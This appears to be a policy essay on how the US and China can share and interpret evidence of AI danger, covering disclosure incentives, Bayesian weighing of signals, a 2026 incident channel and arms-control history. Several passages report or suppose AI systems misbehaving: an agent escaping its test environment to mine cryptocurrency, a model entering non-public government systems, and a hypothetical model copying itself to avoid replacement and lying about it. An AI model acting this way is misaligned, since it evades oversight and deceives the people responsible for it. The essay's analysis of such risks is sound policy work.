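Suppose a government has tested its best model and given it a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It can show its rival the true score or say nothing, but it can't forge a score, and it wants the rival to worry as much as possible. If all governments stayed silent, the rival would expect a score of 50, so a government with a higher score would do better to show it. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 50, and the rival would expect 25. Governments with scores above 25 would now show theirs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until every government with a score above 0 has a reason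 to show it.

If a rival knows that a government wants to frighten it, the government's silence about its test results suggests that the tests found nothing alarming. Silence from a government that wants to look in control suggests that the tests went badly, because it would have published good results. Many governments want both to frighten their rivals and to reassure their investors, so a rival may not know how to interpret their silence.

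Unraveling also stops early if the rival doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government has run the test. A rival that hears nothing then expects a score of about 41, and a government with a lower score stays silent. American officials have this problem with Chinese laboratories. In a December 2025 paper, a team affiliated with Alibaba reported that its ROME agent had opened a connection out of its test environment and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A laboratory that reports nothing similar may have had no such incident, may not have looked for one, or may have hidden it.

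A government may also keep quiet because disclosure reveals what its models can do. If it proves that its model can break into a bank, its rival learns that it has that capability. It may therefore be least willing to share the most alarming evidence.

A government can also mislead its rival with true evidence by sharing only its worst examples. Suppose a harmless model behaves alarmingly in 1 run out of 100, and a dangerous model in 20 out of 100. An alarming result from a single run is then 20 times as likely if the model is dangerous. But a government that has run the test 500 times will almost certainly have an alarming transcript to show even if the model is harmless, so the transcript is almost no evidence of danger. The rival needs to know how many runs there were, and would do better to choose the tests itself.

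### Which evidence a rival can check

The table runs from the evidence that is hardest for a rival to check to the easiest.

| Evidence | What the rival can check | What the sender still controls | What the sender may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published incident reports | Little, unless the incident affected outsiders | Which incidents to publish, and in what detail | Some of its models' abilities |
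| Internal logs | What a model did, if the logs are complete | Which logs to keep and hand over | Research methods and computing power |
| Joint evaluations | How the sender's model behaves while both sides test it | Which model to provide | The model's abilities and weaknesses |
| Tests the rival can rerun | How the rival's own models behave | Which tests to share | Testing methods, and sometimes clues to building a dangerous ability |

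Incident reports are easier to check when somebody else has records of the incident. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australian officials could compare this account with their own server records, but only OpenAI would know what the model had been doing beforehand.

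Tests that the rival can rerun let its own engineers look for the danger on machines they control, but provide no direct evidence about the sender's models.

### One behavior in two laboratories

Chinese and American laboratories may already be finding similar dangers. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. This is one executive's comparison, but Clark had little reason to flatter a Chinese competitor.

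Suppose an American laboratory finds that its model, when told that a newer one will replace it, copies itself to another server and then denies it. The laboratory sends the test to China. The Chinese government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is treacherous, which implies a 3% risk of catastrophe from a race. As in the earlier example of a secret test, the test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if AI is treacherous and 10% of the time if it isn't.

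If the Chinese government thinks Americans would issue the same warning whatever their test had found, its estimate stays at 3%. But if a Chinese laboratory runs the test on its own model and gets an alarming result, the government should raise its estimate to about 10%, whether the Americans are honest, frightened or trying to slow China down. With V at 100, the government would then keep to a joint slowdown that it would have broken at 3%.

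If the Chinese government also believed the American result, and the two models were independent, its estimate would rise to about 18%. But the models may not be independent. American agencies have accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, and a model trained on another's answers might have picked up its bad behavior too. The second result would then be weaker evidence about AI in general, just as the Soviet nuclear winter model was weaker evidence about the climate because it used American assumptions.

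The Americans could also have designed a test that makes harmless models look dangerous. If half of harmless models fail it, an alarming result should raise the Chinese estimate only to about 4%. Chinese engineers can guard against this by first running the test on old, weak models they know are harmless.

A shared result still doesn't show how much either government wants to lead. With V at 600, a government would keep racing after its rival slowed down unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 40%.

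### The incident channel and the testing dialogue

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments took a first step toward exchanging such evidence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) ("China and the US to Restart AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen") reported that Bessent wanted talks in Shenzhen that November to produce a shared view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control. After the visit, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and scheduled the next talks for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

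China and the US left the details for later. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, that time had been very short. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?") proposed that the next round define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

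If each government had to report every AI escape within a fixed time and expected a penalty for hiding one, its rival could take silence as some evidence that nothing had happened. Without such rules, silence could also mean that nobody was using the reporting channel.

On 10 November Bessent expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what a government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

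After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the agreement on human involvement in military decisions a major achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him on that agreement and on chip controls, but not on the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI Dialogue Should Discuss Next"), published in the magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. It suggested that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

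| | American account | Chinese account | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Direct line for serious incidents | Channel for AI-related incidents | No announced alerts, staff or reporting threshold |
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next round in November | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen; no announced meeting of experts |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Absent from the public summary | None announced |
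| Human control of military AI | Trump and Xi agreed on it | Few details | No explanation of how it will work |

Officials may be sharing more in private, where they could be more candid about embarrassing accidents. But the public record so far shows only that the two governments wanted a channel. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

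### How much transparency is safe

Exchanging tests is easier than verifying that a rival has slowed down, which could require inspectors inside its data centers. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without endangering its security.

After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, partly because it feared that their findings would help the United States attack it. The fear had some basis, since American officials said in January 1999 that their spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

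Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some technologies make this trade-off worse. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If it is also widespread in a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection exposes more secrets, and both conditions apply to AI.

Katzke and Futerman accept that the trade-off is severe for AI in general but argue that it is mild for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that outsiders can already see, and to remain separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeds. A government could also keep the project's computers apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about its forces. Katzke and Futerman add that states should tolerate some leaks because they would gain so much from an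 agreement.

In the payoff table, the more a government fears catastrophe, the greater the loss it would accept from inspections. The fearful state gains 180 from replacing a joint race with a joint slowdown, so it would accept inspections that reduce its payoff by less than 180. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would accept a loss of less than 30, and the unafraid state would refuse inspections even if they involved no loss.

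Events since 2024 have weakened the argument that a superintelligence project would be easy to separate from other AI. The companies building the most advanced models also sell them to the public, and Trump has told national security agencies to adopt such models widely. Katzke and Futerman concede that training more efficiently, or across many sites, would make control harder. The trade-off therefore looks severe for inspections inside laboratories but much milder for tests that each side runs at home.

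China has particular reasons to suspect that safety exchanges are a way to learn its secrets. Chinese arms control experts have long argued that transparency about nuclear weapons favors the stronger side, because the weaker side relies on secrecy for protection. In AI, a laboratory's logs could show how many chips it has and where it rents them, and Washington could use that information to tighten its controls.

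Americans have had similar suspicions. In the 1990s, American nuclear laboratories worked with Chinese ones on securing and accounting for nuclear materials. The program collapsed at the end of the decade after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. Singer would keep AI exchanges narrow for similar reasons. The two sides could discuss how to organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialized biological knowledge they give their models.

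### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a way to use shared evidence without a binding agreement. Under "AI safety in parallel", each government makes AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. They warn each other about new dangers and share methods of testing for them, through official talks or, on less sensitive subjects, meetings of outside experts. Sheehan thinks China could learn from American safety research and the United States from Chinese experience in regulating AI.

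Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. He thinks technical discussions often show whether officials have seriously studied a danger and worked on safeguards, which is harder to fake than a statement of concern. A government could still understand a danger well and decide to accept it, so these discussions are better evidence of competence than of fear. Sheehan also insists that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips, as they apparently did in Geneva.

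Learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it. Sheehan would still probably share a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Suppose sharing it cuts the chance of catastrophe from a race by a quarter and loses the sender 2% of V. With V at 600, the fearful government gains 50 and loses 12, so it shares the technique. The unafraid government gains only 2.5 for the same loss, so it does not. Sharing can therefore be a costly signal as well as a source of evidence, but with V at 100 both governments would share, so sharing would not distinguish them.

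Parallel safety work could also make a joint slowdown less attractive. If it cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 1%, the once-fearful state would get 40 from a race and 30 from a joint slowdown, so it would be right to race. But if both governments overestimated what their safety work had achieved, and believed the chance was 1% when it was really 10%, they would choose a race worth −50 over a slowdown worth 30.

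## Weighing the evidence in a particular case

A government has to reach one judgment from a rival's warnings, the way the rival treats its own laboratories and perhaps the results of rerunning the rival's tests. An analyst can list the possible explanations, work out what each one predicts, score the evidence against those predictions and combine the scores. The government can then choose a response, taking into account the harm each kind of mistake would do.

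### Listing the explanations

Three explanations for a rival's professed fear are usually enough to start with. The rival may be afraid and willing to honor a joint slowdown. It may be afraid but opportunistic, like the mildly fearful state in the payoff table, which sincerely proposes a slowdown and then gains by breaking it. Or it may be feigning fear.

People within one government can also want the same proposal for different reasons, so asking only whether the government is sincere can miss some of its motives. In January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko had drafted. Gorbachev saw it as a way to revive stalled talks with Reagan. According to his aide Andrei Grachev, whom the National Security Archive cites, he also "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts.

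The analyst should write down what each explanation predicts before the next piece of evidence arrives, because afterwards people can make almost any act fit the explanation they already favor.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst starts by putting the chance that a rival sincerely fears AI at 30%, a figure invented for this example. The analyst then learns of a summit speech, a warning to the ruling party's officials and a binding limit on the rival's laboratories.

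| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if feigned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| Summit speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Warning to the party's own officials | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 58% |
| Binding limit on its own laboratories | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 89% |

To update the estimate, the analyst converts it into odds by dividing the chance that the fear is sincere by the chance that it isn't. An estimate of 30% gives odds of 3 to 7. The analyst then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and converts the result back into a percentage.

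The limit raises the estimated probability that a government is afraid the most, because frightened governments in the example are far more likely to adopt one than unafraid governments are, even though most frightened governments would not.

The final estimate depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that an unafraid government would adopt the limit, which is the hardest number to guess. If that probability were 0.15, perhaps because the limit would please voters, the estimate would rise only to 73%. The five tests of a self-imposed limit can help an analyst choose this probability.

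If the rival has had ample time to adopt a limit and hasn't, that is also evidence. Since 70% of frightened governments and 95% of unafraid ones would not have adopted one, the estimated probability that the rival is afraid falls from 58% to about 50%.

A rival that is afraid may still break its word, so the chance that it would keep to a joint slowdown is lower than 89%. Suppose the original 30% chance that it was afraid consisted of 10% for a reliable rival, which would keep to the slowdown, and 20% for an opportunist, which would not. Both would be equally likely to give the speech and the party warning, but the reliable rival would adopt the limit 60% of the time and the opportunist 15%. After all three pieces of evidence, the 89% consists of 59% for the reliable rival and 30% for the opportunist.

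### When the evidence has one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the analyst knows whether the rival is afraid. They are not independent if they come from a single coordinated campaign. Suppose any government that adopts the limit also gives the speech and warns its officials as part of the same plan. The speech and the warning then add nothing to the evidence from the limit, so the combined ratio is 6 instead of about 19, and the estimate is 72% instead of 89%.

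The estimate falls further if only deceivers coordinate. An unafraid government then does all three things 5% of the time, while a frightened government, whose officials act separately, does all three 13.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3). The combined ratio is 2.7, which brings the estimate to about 54%.

Analysts can check whether similar warnings have a common cause by comparing their timing, their wording and the offices involved. For example, when *Qiushi*'s website reran Qing Yuan's warning, it showed that the editors endorsed the warning, but it did not add a second independent source.

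### Acting without certainty

A government can act before it is sure. Suppose the receiver puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and its V is 100. By the payoff table's formulas, it gets −50 if both sides race, −80 if it slows alone and 30 if both slow. The rival's limit covers only some of its projects, so the race continues.

If the receiver slows alone, only a reliable rival slows too. If it offers a joint slowdown with inspections, both a reliable rival and an opportunist accept, and the opportunist keeps to the deal because inspectors would catch it cheating. An unafraid rival refuses, and the race continues.

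| Evidence so far | Keep racing | Slow alone | Offer a verified joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −69 | −26 |
| Speech and party warning | −50 | −59 | −4 |
| Speech, party warning and limit | −50 | −15 | 21 |

At the start, when the analyst still thinks the rival is probably feigning, the verified offer is already better than racing. Slowing alone is better than racing only if the chance that the rival is reliable exceeds 27%. After the limit, slowing alone is a good bet, but the verified offer is still worth 36 points more.

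The offer's safety depends on how much cheating inspectors catch. If they missed half of it, an opportunist would still keep the deal, but an unafraid rival would sign and cheat. At the starting estimate, the offer would then be worth about −37, which is still better than racing. If they missed four-fifths, the opportunist would cheat too, and the offer would be worth about −64.

Some other responses are fairly safe even if the fear is feigned. A government can rerun the rival's tests on its own models, agree on what counts as an AI incident, or hold back from a provocative reply, as Perroots did in 1983. Lifting chip controls in return for a speech is riskier, because the rival keeps the chips whatever it believes.

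### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge rivals

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders judge a rival's intentions mostly from their existing beliefs and personal impressions, while intelligence agencies focus on changes in its military capabilities. An earlier article on the same research, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), compared British judgments of Nazi Germany with American judgments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. The research drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and on interviews with former officials.

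Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that this was a man who would keep his word. Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Reagan likewise relied on his impressions of Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits and came to regard as a friend. This served him far better than it had Chamberlain because Gorbachev was a different man. Reagan also had better evidence to go with his impressions, including the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in the spring of 1988.

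Leaders in the same cabinet often disagreed about what an act meant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided the Soviets were determined to expand, partly because he felt Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the rapport they had built in Vienna that June. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives.

The intelligence agencies had a different weakness, which was that they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to judge Soviet intentions. This counted the same belief twice, much as an analyst might count one campaign as three separate signals. An agency could make a similar mistake if it judged a rival's fear of AI by how many chips the rival had, since a frightened government may buy as many chips as a confident one.

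Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the observers were right about their rivals. All three cases concern democracies judging autocracies, so they are a better guide to how Washington might misread Beijing than the reverse.

### Explaining away good conduct

Observers who distrust a rival can attribute its good conduct to pressure. Between 1985 and 1987, American intelligence agencies attributed Gorbachev's cooperation mainly to Soviet economic weakness and fear of falling behind militarily, and described his arms control proposals as propaganda. Yarhi-Milo found that the agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned in another estimate that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty on medium-range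 missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

The pressure was real, so the agencies' hypothesis was reasonable. But they also had to ask how likely a hostile government under the same pressure would have been to make those particular concessions. A Chinese slowdown in AI would immediately raise the same question, because some Americans would attribute the slowdown to a shortage of chips.

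Hawks and doves can also draw different conclusions from the same costly signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. A government that limits its own AI laboratories may therefore persuade only the foreigners who were already inclined to believe it.

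Sometimes people object to who made a proposal more than to what it contains. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a proposal to cut both superpowers' nuclear weapons drastically. Among those told that Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% of those told that it came from Gorbachev.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan less favorably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, which attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Israeli Arabs and Jewish hawks each saw the proposal as relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, but Jewish doves did not.

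Suspicion of a rival's proposal can be rational. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is a reasonable clue. This clue should matter less as the terms become easier to check. An American official may sensibly wonder why Beijing likes a vague pledge on AI safety, but can judge a proposed cap on computing power by its terms.

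Rewarding accuracy may help analysts judge a rival's motives. Waytz (2014) studied a bias that makes it hard for people to see love of one's own side as a motive for an adversary's actions. Among Israelis, this bias strengthened beliefs and intentions that make the conflict with the Palestinians harder to resolve. Offering American Democrats and Republicans money for accurately judging the other party reduced the bias. Intelligence agencies could reward analysts for accurate forecasts, though they may wait years to learn whether a rival was really afraid.

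### Warning signs on both sides

If the rival asks the listener for concessions, such as chips, whenever it mentions extinction, the listener should check what the rival would give up under its own proposal. If it would give up nothing, the likelihood ratio should be close to 1, meaning that a rival without the fear would be about as likely to make the same statements.

Another reason to doubt a rival's professed fear is that it appears only in what the rival writes for foreigners. An analyst can check for this by reading what the rival writes for its own people. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, comparing 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and leaving out international declarations. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked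 except privacy. Many of the shared concerns were ordinary, such as transparency and reliability, so this agreement doesn't show that either government fears catastrophe. They also collected the documents in April 2024, before Chinese regulators first described a loss of control.

Officials in the listening state can't learn from a rival's concessions if they dismiss every one as a trick. If they would draw the same conclusion whether the rival halted training or refused to, they are treating both acts as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. To guard against this, they can say in advance which acts would change their minds. From 1987 Reagan publicly named steps he wanted Gorbachev to take, including leaving Afghanistan and letting more people emigrate, and he took notice when some of them happened. A rival can take the easy steps on such a list for show, so the list should include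 some that a government without a real fear of AI catastrophe would be very reluctant to take.

A leader's tone is also weak evidence of sincerity, as it was for Chamberlain. A summit can still produce useful evidence, such as a specific promise that others can later check. Before the meeting, officials could write down their estimate of the other leader's sincerity and what the leader might say to change it. A colleague who stayed at home could then score the transcript without being influenced by the leader's charm. CSET suggests that policymakers rehearse costly signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them with rivals as well as allies. Americans playing the Chinese government in such an exercise might find their own preferred signal unconvincing.
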